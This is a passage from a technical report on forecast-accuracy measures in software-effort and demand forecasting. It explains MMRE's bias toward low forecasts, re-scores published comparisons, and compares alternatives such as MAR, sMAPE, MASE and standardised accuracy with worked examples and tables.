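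Cross-validation complicates the tests further because the fits share most of their data, so their errors are not independent. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites a theorem by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution. Standard errors like those in the table above are exact only for forecasts fixed in advance.

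Counting wins also leaves out how much a wrong choice increases the error. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) measures both how often a procedure picks the best available model and by what percentage the chosen model's error exceeds the best one's. The same calculation with MAR makes the 2005 results look less alarming. Analogy, which averages five similar projects, has a MAR about 20% higher than the true median. If choosing by MAR picks analogy in 15% of samples, MAR increases by around 3% on average. A procedure that picked analogy nearly every time would increase it by almost the full 20%.

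## Re-analyses of real software projects and the measures used since

Nobody knows the true model for real projects, so researchers can't count how often MMRE ranks it first. They can instead check whether the model that won a published comparison still wins under another measure, and whether it also gave the lower forecasts.

### Three models of the Desharnais projects

Kitchenham and colleagues compared three models of the 81 projects that Desharnais had collected. The 2003 simulation was later modelled on the same data. All three models predict effort from function points. The first is an ordinary least-squares line, the second is a median regression, and the third is a least-squares line fitted to the logarithms, with its predictions converted back to hours.

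They looked at the ratio of forecast to actual effort, z = ŷ/y, which is 1 for a perfect forecast.

| | Least squares | Median regression | Logarithmic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRE | 0.697 | 0.652 | 0.599 |
| PRED(25) | 42% | 42% | 31% |
| Mean of z | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Median of z | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation of z | 1.29 | 1.21 | 1.09 |

The logarithmic model has the best MMRE and the worst PRED(25). Kitchenham and colleagues explain this rank reversal by arguing that the two measures describe the distribution of z, not accuracy. MRE is the distance between z and 1, so they treat MMRE as a measure of how widely z is spread. PRED(25) is the share of z values between 0.75 and 1.25, which they treat as a measure of how sharply the distribution peaks. One model's z values can be both less spread out and less peaked than another's, so the two measures can rank the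 models differently.

The data support the point about peakedness. If z followed a normal distribution around 1, the three MMREs would correspond to PRED(25) values of about 23% to 26%. The actual values are higher, especially for the two models fitted in hours, so PRED(25) contains information about shape that MMRE lacks.

But MMRE and PRED(25) also depend on the general level of the forecasts. A model that always forecasts 1.3 times the actual effort has no spread and a perfectly sharp peak, yet its MMRE is 30% and its PRED(25) is zero. Kitchenham and colleagues recognise this for MMRE and recommend boxplots of z or of the residuals because these make a constant error in one direction easy to see.

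Cutting every forecast by a tenth also cuts the standard deviation of z by a tenth. Dividing each standard deviation in the table by the mean of z removes this effect and gives 0.88, 0.87 and 0.87. The logarithmic model's ratios are therefore less spread out almost entirely because its forecasts are lower. This is the bias toward low forecasts again, and MMRE ranks the models in exactly the order of their mean ratios, lowest first.

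A researcher who tested only the MREs for significance could have reported that logarithmic regression was clearly the best model. In paired tests on the MREs of the same projects, Kitchenham and colleagues found the logarithmic model significantly better than both others (p < 0.01), but they found no significant difference between any of the models when they tested the absolute residuals.

Kitchenham and colleagues also object to favouring low forecasts on practical grounds, because underestimates usually do more harm to a software project than overestimates.

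All three models predicted the projects they were fitted to, so the figures measure fit, not accuracy in forecasting new projects. This doesn't affect the disagreement between the measures.

An earlier working paper by the same group shows that disagreement also arises because each fitting method does best by its own criterion. In *Assessing Prediction Systems*, Kitchenham, MacDonell and colleagues (1999) fitted several models to 33 projects from 1979, the largest of which took more than 10,000 person-months. Least squares brought the total error to almost zero but left a median residual of −80 person-months. Median regression brought the median residual to zero, but its forecasts were 10,706 person-months too low in total. A company that used median regression to set a total budget for these projects would have budgeted far too little.

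### Three published comparisons scored again

Shepperd and MacDonell re-analysed three published studies, all co-authored by Shepperd, who wanted to show that he was as "culpable" as anyone else in the field. They measured error with MAR and added random guessing as a benchmark. They guessed each project's effort by taking the actual effort of another project drawn at random from the same data set, and repeated this about 1,000 times.

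| Data set | Method | MAR | MMRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom1 | Stepwise regression | 124.7 | 85.6% |
| | Analogy | 136.0 | 38.8% |
| | Random guessing | 269.2 | 237.1% |
| Atkinson | Regression toward the mean | 291.6 | 84% |
| | Analogy, a variant | 331.6 | 99% |
| | Random guessing | 283.0 | 86.2% |
| Desharnais | Analogy with selected predictors and projects | 1,346 | 31% |
| | Analogy with selected predictors | 1,794 | 46% |
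| | Analogy | 2,265 | 52% |
| | Random guessing | 4,149 | 142% |

#### Telecom1

The Telecom1 comparison comes from a 1997 study that tested analogy against stepwise regression on nine data sets. Stepwise regression adds or drops predictors one at a time according to how much they improve the fit. Analogy's MMRE was less than half that of regression, and the study concluded that analogy was better. But regression does slightly better on MAR.

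Shepperd and MacDonell trace much of the reversal to one project. Its actual effort was 992, but analogy forecast 123. The absolute residual is 869, more than six times analogy's average. But because the forecast was too low, the MRE is only 88%, little more than twice analogy's average, so MMRE gives little weight to analogy's worst miss.

The second reason they give is that least-squares regression minimises squared errors, so judging it by a very different measure is unfair. By the same reasoning, MAR, which is lowest for forecasts of the median, doesn't suit regression perfectly either, yet regression had the lower MAR.

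The difference in MAR is small. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be larger than another, gave p = 0.714 for the absolute residuals. This is not enough to support Shepperd and MacDonell's conclusion that there is very likely no difference between the methods, because a high p-value can also come from having too few projects. The test also treats the residuals as two separate samples, although both methods forecast the same projects. A paired test could have detected a smaller difference. The re-analysis does establish that the large advantage of analogy existed only in relative errors.

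Using the median of the MREs instead of the mean makes the gap much smaller but doesn't restore the order. MdMRE is 30.4% for analogy and 36.2% for regression, so analogy still comes first.

#### Atkinson and Desharnais

The 2005 Atkinson study tested a method that adjusts analogy-based estimates toward the average. The adjusted estimates beat the unadjusted ones on both MAR and MMRE, so the choice of measure did not affect the published ranking. However, both methods had a higher MAR than a typical run of random guessing, and neither came near 210.8, the MAR that only one run of guessing in twenty would beat. The study had no benchmark that would have revealed this.

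MMRE would have hidden some of this even with a benchmark. The adjusted method's MMRE of 84% is slightly better than the 86.2% of a typical random guess, while its MAR is slightly worse. Shepperd and MacDonell caution that neither method is necessarily poor in general. Both used the productivity of a similar project, an unusual form of analogy that assumes effort rises in proportion to size.

A third study compared ordinary analogy with two improved versions on 77 of the Desharnais projects. One version searched for the most useful predictors, and the other also searched for past projects to leave out. MMRE and MAR ranked the three methods in the same order, and significance tests on the absolute residuals supported that ranking. The best version's MAR was 41% lower than that of ordinary analogy, and an improvement that large can easily outweigh a difference in how high or low the forecasts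 are.

Shepperd and MacDonell divide the improvement by the standard deviation of ordinary analogy's absolute residuals and call the result, 0.345, a small effect by the usual convention. This seems too harsh, since the standard deviation is large mainly because a few projects are much harder to forecast than the rest. A company that cut its average error by two fifths would be unlikely to consider the improvement small.

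### How far these cases generalise

Shepperd and MacDonell chose the three studies mostly for convenience and say that they are not a random sample. They found it "depressingly easy" to find problems but could not say how common such problems are, and they called for a thorough audit of published results. One of the studies used nine data sets, of which they re-analysed only Telecom1. The projects in these data sets aren't random samples either, because researchers use whatever data companies have been willing to share.

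The true model for Telecom1 is also unknown, so the reasons to trust MAR over MMRE there have to come from theory. Someone who wanted to predict the most likely effort, and believed effort was log-normal, could defend the original ranking.

### Whether relative errors shrink as projects grow

One defence of MMRE is that it makes errors on small and large projects comparable. This holds only if the typical MRE is about the same for projects of all sizes. If small projects usually had larger MREs, the MMRE of a data set would depend on how many small projects it contained.

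In two conference papers, Erik Stensrud and his colleagues plotted MRE against actual effort for five data sets and found that larger projects tended to have smaller MREs. In *A Further Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between MRE and Project Size* (2003), they then plotted MRE against predicted effort for the same data, and the results suggested that MRE and project size were uncorrelated.

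An invented example shows how both results can be true of the same projects. Suppose a company forecasts 500 hours for three projects, 1,000 for three more and 2,000 for another three. In each group, one project takes half the forecast, one takes exactly the forecast and one takes double. The MREs are 100%, 0% and 50%, so the average is 50% in every group and is unrelated to the size of the forecast.

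Now sort the same nine projects by the hours they actually took:

| Projects | Average MRE, sorted by forecast | Average MRE, sorted by actual effort |
|---|---|---|
| Three smallest | 50% | 67% |
| Three in the middle | 50% | 50% |
| Three largest | 50% | 33% |

The pattern in the last column comes from sorting the projects by actual effort. The small group gains projects that took less effort than expected, and their MREs are high because the error is divided by a small actual effort. Projects that overran move into the large group, and their MREs cannot exceed 100%.

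Sorting by forecast is more useful, because a manager knows the forecast when deciding how far to trust it. Kitchenham and colleagues had made a similar point in 2001, noting that statisticians normally plot residuals against the estimates, not the actual values.

Stensrud and colleagues describe a lack of correlation between MRE and forecast size as necessary but not sufficient for MMRE to be meaningful. The example confirms that it is not sufficient. If the company halved all nine forecasts, the MREs in each group would be 0%, 50% and 75%, and MMRE would fall from 50% to 42%. MRE would still be unrelated to forecast size, but MMRE would still be biased towards forecasts that are too low.

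### Models fitted or selected by relative error

In theory, fitting a model by minimising MMRE lowers its forecasts, and researchers have seen the same tendency in real project data. Miyazaki and colleagues in 1994 and Lokan in 2005 both fitted effort models by minimising relative error and got forecasts that were too low.

Many methods use MMRE less directly, to decide which project characteristics the model should consider. ANGEL, the estimation-by-analogy tool behind the 1997 study, tries combinations of characteristics and typically keeps the one with the best MMRE or PRED. Azzeh (2017), in *Dataset Quality Assessment*, compared ANGEL with an existing method, Analogy-X, and his own, EBA+. Both choose characteristics by statistical correlation instead, and EBA+ also removes projects that don't fit the general pattern.

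On 24 projects collected by Albrecht, the MMREs were 59.2% for EBA+, 63.5% for ANGEL and 97.8% for Analogy-X. But when Azzeh compared the absolute residuals, measured in hours, he found no significant difference between EBA+ and either of the other models (p = 0.783 and 0.881), even though the MMRE of EBA+ was almost 39 percentage points lower than that of Analogy-X. Twenty-four projects are too few to rule out a real difference.

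Azzeh's results for 62 projects from a Finnish bank, known as the Maxwell data, show how a few projects can strongly affect an MMRE. EBA+ and ANGEL selected the same two characteristics and differed only because EBA+ dropped three projects. The MMRE was 51.6% for EBA+ and 65.8% for ANGEL. EBA+'s PRED(25) of 25.4% corresponds to 15 projects out of 59, so the dropped projects were apparently missing from the test as well. If the other forecasts had stayed the same, an average MRE of 345% for those three projects would explain the whole difference. Azzeh's test of the absolute residuals again found no significant difference between EBA+ and ANGEL (p = 0.32), but it did find one between EBA+ and Analogy-X (p = 0.02).

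### How often researchers still use MMRE

Shepperd and MacDonell ended their 2012 paper with a plea to stop using MMRE. In *Neural Network Models for Software Development Effort Estimation*, Nassif, Azzeh and colleagues (2016) followed that advice and compared four types of neural network by MAR. They say that around 80% of effort-estimation models are judged by biased measures such as MMRE, but give no source for the figure.

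A more recent count is much lower. In *Classifier Ensembles for Software Development Team Effort Estimation*, a review of studies published between 2019 and 2025, da Silva, Duarte and Nascimento recorded the measures used in 27 studies of models that combine several methods.

| Measure | Studies out of 27 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (the same as MAR) | 15 | 56% |
| PRED | 9 | 33% |
| Standardised accuracy, which compares MAR with random guessing | 8 | 30% |
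| Root mean squared error | 8 | 30% |
| MMRE | 7 | 26% |
| MdMRE | 4 | 15% |

The count by da Silva and colleagues shows that MMRE is no longer the automatic choice in the one family of methods they reviewed. It doesn't prove a decline from 80% to 26%, because they covered only that family and their category for MMRE is narrower than "biased measures". According to the review's listing, four of the seven studies with MMRE reported no measure based on absolute or squared errors in hours, so a reader of those four could not detect a reversal like the one on Telecom1.

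MMRE is still better regarded elsewhere. *Software Cost and Effort Estimation Current Approaches and Future Trends*, a review of 52 articles, found it to be the preferred accuracy measure. In their 2025 conference paper, *AI-Based Approaches for Software Tasks Effort Estimation*, Rossi and Fontoura reviewed 66 studies from 2014 to 2024. They call MMRE, MdMRE and PRED "critical for assessing model accuracy" and don't mention any bias.

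*Review and Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Software Effort Estimation* lists MMRE and MAPE as two of five widely adopted measures, although they are normally the same formula. A method that forecasts low would score well on both, and this would look like two separate pieces of evidence in its favor. Jørgensen's suspicion that the separate name cut software engineers off from the forecasting literature looks reasonable here.

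Papers on new methods also still report MMRE. *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques*, from October 2025, used it together with MdMRE, PRED and the mean squared error. Two months later, Chintada and Cheera (2025), in *Enhancing Analogy-Based Software Effort Estimation with Firefly Algorithm Optimization*, reported it alongside MAE and two squared-error measures for a version of analogy-based estimation that searches for the best weight for each project characteristic. Reporting several measures at least lets readers compare them. But Chintada and Cheera set aside a third of each data set for testing, and one of their data sets has only 15 projects. Its MMRE is therefore an average over about five forecasts, and a single large overestimate could determine most of its value.

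In *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, Ihsine and Ihsine (November 2026) rely on the average size of the log accuracy ratio instead of MMRE because of MMRE's known problems. They tested combinations of three models on four public data sets, splitting each set 100 times into projects for fitting and projects for testing.

In one data set, a human estimator recorded a forecast for each of 145 projects. These forecasts had an average log error of 0.239, or a factor of about 1.27. Averaging them equally with the three much weaker models raised the error to 0.455, or a factor of about 1.58. In the other three data sets, every way of combining the models reduced the average error, by between 1.3% and 8.6%.

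The 100 splits reuse the same projects, so Ihsine and Ihsine applied a significance test that allows for the overlap. None of the reductions passed the test, and Ihsine and Ihsine don't claim them as established. One combination had beaten the best single model on 83 of the 100 splits in two of the data sets, so a researcher who only counted wins could have announced it as a new best method.

### Papers that state the bias the wrong way round

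Some researchers know that MMRE has been criticized but misunderstand the criticism. Da Silva and colleagues mention only its sensitivity to extreme values. A reader who thinks that is the whole problem will probably switch to MdMRE, which still ranked analogy first on Telecom1.

In *Dataset Quality Assessment*, Azzeh cites the criticism but writes that MMRE often leads to overestimation, when in fact it often leads to underestimation. The mistake did not affect his main comparisons, because he tested the absolute residuals in response to the criticism. He also co-wrote the 2016 neural-network paper, in which Nassif and colleagues describe the direction of the bias correctly.

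Azzeh, Neagu and Cowling (2017) made the same error in *Software Stage-Effort Estimation Using Association Rule Mining and Fuzzy Set Theory*. They predicted the effort for each stage of 34 projects from the effort spent on earlier stages. They had stated that MMRE leads to overestimation, so they were surprised to find mostly underestimation in their results, and they suggested that the effort records lacked a consistent structure.

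Azzeh and colleagues measured underestimation with the average of (y − ŷ)/y, which ranged from −3% to −33% for the five stages they predicted. This formula gives a negative value when the forecast (ŷ) is higher than the actual effort (y), but they interpreted the negative values as forecasts that were too low.

Even with the sign corrected, the figures wouldn't prove that the forecasts were too high. Jørgensen's simulation of this average showed that it can make a perfect forecast look too high.

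## Proposed replacements and the forecasts they favour

Researchers who give up MMRE have many alternatives. Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, classified more than 40 measures and remarked that the search for a single ideal one keeps producing more. Each measure in this classification combines three choices: how to measure the distance between forecast and actual value, what to divide it by, and how to average the results. All three can affect which forecast scores best. Dividing by a number fixed before the outcome is known does not change the target quantity, but dividing by the outcome or the forecast usually does.

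### Dividing by the forecast

MMER is appealing in practice because it divides by the forecast, which, as *Error measures* points out, is less likely to be zero than the actual value. But it reverses MMRE's bias and, for log-normal outcomes, favours forecasts higher than even the mean.

Zeros still cause a problem, though a different one. When nothing sells, every positive forecast has an error of 100%, so forecasts of 1 and 1,000 units get the same score.

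### Balanced errors and the symmetric MAPE

Miyazaki and colleagues proposed balanced relative errors for software projects in the early 1990s. In MBRE the divisor is the smaller of forecast and actual value, and in MIBRE the larger. The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), which comes from the forecasting literature, divides by the average of the two:

sMAPE = mean of |y − ŷ| / ((y + ŷ) / 2)

All three were meant to cure the unequal treatment of high and low forecasts. For positive values they depend only on the factor by which the forecast is wrong, as the log accuracy ratio does, and not on the direction:

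| Forecast wrong by a factor of | MRE, too low | MRE, too high | MBRE | MIBRE | sMAPE | Size of log accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 90% | 900% | 900% | 90% | 164% | 2.30 |
| 100 | 99% | 9,900% | 9,900% | 99% | 196% | 4.61 |

MBRE always uses the larger of the two MREs, and MIBRE uses the smaller. A single very bad forecast can therefore dominate an MBRE, while MIBRE and sMAPE are only slightly higher for a forecast that is wrong by a factor of a hundred than for one that is wrong by a factor of ten.

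Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, kept the actual value fixed and compared forecasts equally far above and below it. By this test, MMRE is symmetric but sMAPE is not. If the actual value is 10, forecasts of 9 and 11 both have an MRE of 10%, but their sMAPEs are 10.5% and 9.5%, because the lower forecast also lowers the divisor.

sMAPE does not necessarily favour high forecasts. A forecaster has to commit to one number while the outcome varies. If the forecast is 10, outcomes of 9 and 11 give sMAPEs of 10.5% and 9.5%, so overshooting by one unit gives a slightly larger error than undershooting by one. The MREs are 11.1% and 9.1%, a larger gap in the same direction.

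*Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, an INSEAD working paper, recommended reporting results with sMAPE and the mean squared error. sMAPE has since fallen out of favour. R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* lists several versions of its formula, some of which were published with the wrong range. If the data can be negative, the divisor can be close to zero and the error can become infinite.

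Kolassa (2026) concludes in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that sMAPE "should not be used" at all. When the actual value is zero, sMAPE is 200% for any positive forecast. For products sold in whole units, it always favours a whole-number forecast, which is zero if sales are rare enough. These objections are strong for shops with slow-moving products, but they don't apply to software projects, whose effort is never zero.

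### The log accuracy ratio

The log accuracy ratio has no upper limit, unlike MIBRE and sMAPE. Averaging its square favours forecasts of the geometric mean, as Tofallis showed, while averaging its absolute value favours forecasts of the median. The median result holds for any distribution of positive outcomes, because taking logarithms does not change which outcome is in the middle.

Under log-normal errors the geometric mean and the median coincide, and the balanced errors and sMAPE reward the same forecast. The gamma distribution used earlier, with a shape of 2, separates them. Here are the best forecasts for both distributions when the mean is 1,000 hours, rounded to the nearest ten:

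| Measure | Log-normal, σ = 0.6 | Gamma, shape 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MMRE | 580 | 350 |
| MBRE | 840 | 730 |
| Squared log accuracy ratio | 840 | 760 |
| Absolute log accuracy ratio, MAR | 840 | 840 |
| sMAPE | 840 | 870 |
| MIBRE | 840 | 900 |
| Squared error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MMER | 1,200 | 1,340 |

Every measure between MMRE and squared error favours a forecast below the mean, but none favours one nearly as low as MMRE does. An analyst content with a forecast near the median could use any of them.

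The log accuracy ratio suits quantities that range over several orders of magnitude. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos report on radiation around the Earth, recommends two measures based on it. To check for bias, an analyst takes the median of the log accuracy ratios. To judge accuracy, the analyst takes the median of their absolute values and converts it back into a percentage, known as the median symmetric accuracy. Medians protect against a few extreme values, but they hide how bad the worse half of the forecasts is.

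The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a common fix is to add 1 to both the forecast and the actual value. This again changes which forecast the measure favours. Suppose a product sells nothing on seven days out of ten, one unit on two days and three units on one day. Mean sales are 0.5 units a day, but the forecast that minimises the squared log error after adding 1 is 0.32.

### Weighted MAPE

Weighted MAPE, Σ|y − ŷ| / Σy, is a percentage that managers can read. It divides the total error by the total of the actual values, so one small actual value can't inflate it as it can MMRE. It equals MAR divided by the mean actual value, so it ranks two models tested on the same cases exactly as MAR does, and it favours forecasts of the median.

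Calculating weighted MAPE separately for many short series and then averaging the results brings back a bias toward low forecasts. With one case per series, weighted MAPE equals MRE and the full bias returns, while with a few cases per series only part of it does. Pooling all the cases first avoids this, but the best-selling products then determine the result.

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) complain in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that researchers keep inventing measures without understanding why dividing by a series' mean doesn't solve every scaling problem. One reason is that the mean may not be stable. If a product's sales grow tenfold during the test, their average describes neither the start nor the end.

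### MASE

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, began with the problem that some error measures can become infinite. They applied the usual measures to three ordinary series, including monthly sales of a lubricant and monthly returns on Disney shares. The series contained zeros, negative values or repeated values. Of the measures designed to compare accuracy across series, only their own gave a usable number for all three.

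The mean absolute scaled error divides a method's MAR by that of a naive forecast, which repeats the latest value, on the past data:

MASE = MAR / [ (1/(n − 1)) · Σ|yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁| ]

The sum runs from the second of the n past observations to the last. The divisor is zero only if all the past values are equal.

Because the past is fixed before anyone forecasts, the divisor doesn't shift the target. MASE rewards the median, just as MAR does.

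MASE values are easy to misread, because a method can score above 1 and still beat the naive forecast over the same horizon. The divisor uses forecasts one period ahead, while the method may have had to forecast a year ahead. *Error measures* cites a comparison in which competitive methods had MASEs of 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data. It also warns that analysts often calculate the divisor on the test period by mistake.

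Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013) relay another objection to MASE in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*. Two products can have identical forecasts and identical sales during the test but different MASEs, because their earlier sales differed. An average over many products therefore gives more weight to those whose earlier sales varied less.

### Errors relative to a benchmark

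Some measures compare each error with the error of a benchmark method on the same case. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, examined such measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series. To calibrate a model on a set of series, they recommended the geometric mean relative absolute error (GMRAE), which is the geometric mean of |error of the method| / |error of the naive forecast|.

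The geometric mean in GMRAE prevents a few huge ratios from dominating, but it also changes which forecast scores best. For a log-normal outcome with median m, the best forecast is m·exp(−σ²/2), halfway between the mode and the median on the log scale. With a mean of 1,000 hours and a σ of 0.6, that is about 700 hours. GMRAE therefore favours low forecasts less strongly than MMRE does, but more strongly than MAR does.

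It also favours a method that is often nearly right and occasionally far off. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring Forecasting Accuracy*, compared two methods whose errors had the same variance, one with normal errors and the other with errors from a heavy-tailed t-distribution. The heavy-tailed method had a GMRAE of 0.69 relative to the other, which suggests it was far better. The two methods had equal root mean squared errors, and the ratio of their MARs works out at 0.80.

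GMRAE also requires a division by zero if the benchmark is exactly right even once, and it becomes zero if the tested method is exactly right even once. Analysts usually drop such cases, so a method gets no credit for a perfect forecast.

Davydenko and Fildes propose taking the ratio later, after averaging the errors within each series. For series i, let rᵢ be the method's MAR divided by the benchmark's MAR, and nᵢ the number of forecasts. Then

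AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ nᵢ·ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ )

Two products illustrate their case for the geometric mean. Suppose the benchmark has a MAR of 100 units on both, and a new method has 50 on the first and 200 on the second. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so the new method looks worse. If the two methods swap roles, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the old benchmark looks worse by the same 25%. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases, so neither method looks worse.

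Davydenko and Fildes show that MASE can amount to an ordinary average of such ratios, so it overrates the naive benchmark. The swap leads to a contradiction only when one of the methods being compared is the benchmark itself, because any two other methods share the same divisors.

Whether a halved error on one product makes up for a doubled error on another depends on what the errors cost. In the example, the new method's MARs add up to 250 units and the benchmark's to 200. If a unit of error costs the same for both products, the benchmark is the better choice, but the geometric mean does not show this. The geometric mean is more suitable when the products differ too much in scale for their units to be added.

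Within each series, AvgRelMAE favours forecasts of the median, as MAR does. With only one forecast per series it is the same as GMRAE, but the distortion this causes became negligible in Davydenko and Fildes's experiments when each series had more than four forecasts. AvgRelMAE requires both methods to have a non-zero MAR on every series. Davydenko and Fildes also note that mean squared errors could be used instead of MARs, which would favour forecasts of the mean.

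### Standardised accuracy and its baseline

Shepperd and MacDonell proposed standardised accuracy (SA) to make MAR readable:

SA = (1 − MAR / MAR₀) × 100%

MAR₀ is the average MAR of random guessing, which they estimated by simulation in their re-analyses. *Exact Mean Absolute Error of Baseline Predictor, MARP0* (Langdon, Dolado and colleagues, 2016) replaced the simulation with an exact calculation. Random guessing is equally likely to pair any two projects, so its expected error is the average absolute difference between the two projects' actual values across all pairs.

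The four invented projects at the start of the report took 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 hours. The six pairwise differences between them add up to 5,900 hours and average 983. Model A has a MAR of 300 and therefore an SA of 69%, while Model B has a MAR of 365 and an SA of 63%.

*Bellwethers* (2017) uses a slightly different formula, (2/n²) · Σ|yᵢ − yⱼ| over all pairs. Dividing by n² instead of n(n − 1) allows a project's own effort to be drawn as the guess for that project, which Shepperd and MacDonell rule out. This lowers the baseline to 738 hours here and model A's SA to 59%. With the 77 Desharnais projects, the baseline falls by only 1.3%. Papers that compare SAs on small data sets should state which formula they use.

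The simulation is still useful because the formula gives the exact average but not the MAR that only one in twenty runs of guessing would beat.

Forecasting each of the four projects by the mean of the other three gives a MAR of 767 hours, well below the 983 for random guessing, because the guesses vary as well as the projects. Shepperd and MacDonell are therefore wrong on one detail when they write that, over many runs, the random-guessing baseline converges on the result of using the sample mean.

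This makes a positive SA easy to get. If efforts across projects are log-normal with a σ of 1, always forecasting the overall median gives an SA of 34%, and always forecasting the mean gives 26%. A negative SA is a clear warning, but an SA of 30% may reflect no knowledge of individual projects. A constant median forecast would be a stricter baseline.

### Are MAR and standardised accuracy unbiased?

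Shepperd and MacDonell call MAR unbiased because it is not based on ratios, and they call SA unbiased too. *Dynamic Prediction of Delays in Software Projects* (2023) also calls the exact baseline unbiased. The description is correct in one sense, because a miss of 90 hours counts as 90 hours whether the forecast was too high or too low.

MAR treats equal misses equally, but it favours forecasts of the median over forecasts of the mean. For log-normal effort, the median is 16% below the mean at a σ of 0.6 and 39% below it at a σ of 1. If one perfectly informed model forecasts the mean and another forecasts the median, calculation shows that at a σ of 0.6 MAR ranks the median model first in about three quarters of samples of 30 projects. SA always gives the same ranking as MAR because it divides both models' MARs by the same baseline.

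MAR is therefore a valid measure for forecasts of the median. For forecasts of the mean, it is biased in the same direction as MMRE, but much less.

The bias can also decide which method wins a comparison. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that compare models by MAR when only the newly proposed model was trained to minimise absolute errors and all its rivals were trained on squared errors. The new model then forecasts the median and the rivals forecast the mean, which gives the new model an advantage under MAR regardless of how well it uses the data.

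### A product that seldom sells

Intermittent demand, in which most periods have no sales, turns this modest bias into a complete failure. Consider an invented product with these daily sales over 16 past days:

2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0

A product's mean sales are 0.5 units a day. Over the next ten days it sells 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1 units, again with a mean of 0.5. One forecaster predicts zero every day, and another predicts 0.5.

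The zero forecast's errors total 5 units, so its MAR is 0.5. The mean forecast is off by 0.5 on each of the seven days without sales, by 0.5 on each of the two days with one sale and by 2.5 on the remaining day. Its errors total 7 units, so its MAR is 0.7. The 15 day-to-day changes in the past data total 12 units, and their average of 0.8 is the divisor for MASE.

| Measure | Forecast 0 | Forecast 0.5 | Better forecast |
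|---|---|---|---|
| MAR | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Weighted MAPE | 100% | 140% | 0 |
| MASE | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Standardised accuracy | 42% | 19% | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.5 |

The zero forecast scores best on the first four measures because median daily sales are zero. Its SA of 42% would look respectable in a table of results. The forecast that gets the total right scores best only on squared error.

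MMRE is undefined for this product because some days have no sales. Some software omits those days without warning, and the constant forecast with the lowest MMRE is then 1 unit, twice the mean. MMER favours an even higher forecast of 3 units.

Hyndman and Koehler recommended MASE partly because intermittent series contain zeros. MASE can be calculated for these series, but it may still reward a useless forecast. This can happen even when sales are not very rare. If daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, the median is zero whenever the mean is below about 0.69.

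Prestwich and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation of 100,000 periods, in which a product sold in one period out of five, nearly always a single unit. The zero forecast had the lowest MAR, 0.201, compared with 0.321 for simple exponential smoothing and 0.318 for Croston's method, which estimates the size of sales and the gaps between them separately. Croston's method had the lowest mean squared error, 0.163, followed by smoothing with 0.169 and the zero forecast with 0.202.

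They also rejected the squared error, because it failed in some runs where sales came in streaks. This rejection is less convincing, because it rests on their axiom that Croston's method must beat smoothing. In a streak, yesterday's sales carry information about today's, and smoothing reacts to it faster, so the squared error may have ranked the two methods correctly.

Their own solution compares each forecast with the mean of the underlying process instead of the actual sales. That mean is known in a simulation, but with real sales one must estimate it, and the ranking then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

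Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, took the simpler way out. Their contest covered 42,840 series of Walmart sales, many with long runs of zeros, and its aim was to forecast average sales. They rejected absolute errors because these would favour methods that forecast close to zero. They used the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) instead, which is the square root of

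mean of (y − ŷ)² over the test period / mean of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)² over the past data

For the invented product, the RMSSE is 0.80 for the zero forecast and 0.70 for the mean. The measure averages square roots across series, not the squares, so its target is only approximately the mean. Because it squares errors, a few days with exceptional sales can also strongly influence the result.

### The measures side by side

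The target column assumes positive, right-skewed outcomes, and targets marked "log-normal" are exact only for that distribution. RSD and LSD are the two measures from the 2003 simulation. In their formulas, x is project size, e = ln y − ln ŷ and s² is the variance of e.

| Measure | Formula | Target quantity | Behaviour at zero | Comparable across series? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRE | mean of \|y − ŷ\| / y | Median of order −1, the mode if log-normal | Undefined if an actual value is zero | Yes, but small actual values dominate |
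| MdMRE | median of \|y − ŷ\| / y | No standard quantity, somewhat below the median if log-normal | Undefined if an actual value is zero | Yes |
| PRED(25) | share with \|y − ŷ\| ≤ 0.25·y | No standard quantity, just below the median if log-normal | A zero counts as a hit only for a zero forecast | Yes |
| MMER | mean of \|y − ŷ\| / ŷ | Above the mean if log-normal | 100% at a zero actual value, undefined at a zero forecast | Yes, but small forecasts dominate |
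| MBRE | mean of \|y − ŷ\| / min(y, ŷ) | Median if log-normal | Undefined if either is zero | Yes, but the worst cases dominate |
| MIBRE | mean of \|y − ŷ\| / max(y, ŷ) | Median if log-normal | 100% if only one is zero | Yes |
| sMAPE | mean of 2\|y − ŷ\| / (y + ŷ) | Median if log-normal | 200% if only one is zero | Yes |
| Squared log accuracy ratio | mean of (ln(ŷ / y))² | Geometric mean | Undefined if either is zero | Yes |
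| Absolute log accuracy ratio | mean of \|ln(ŷ / y)\| | Median | Undefined if either is zero | Yes |
| MAR | mean of \|y − ŷ\| | Median | Defined, but can reward a zero forecast | No, keeps the unit of the data |
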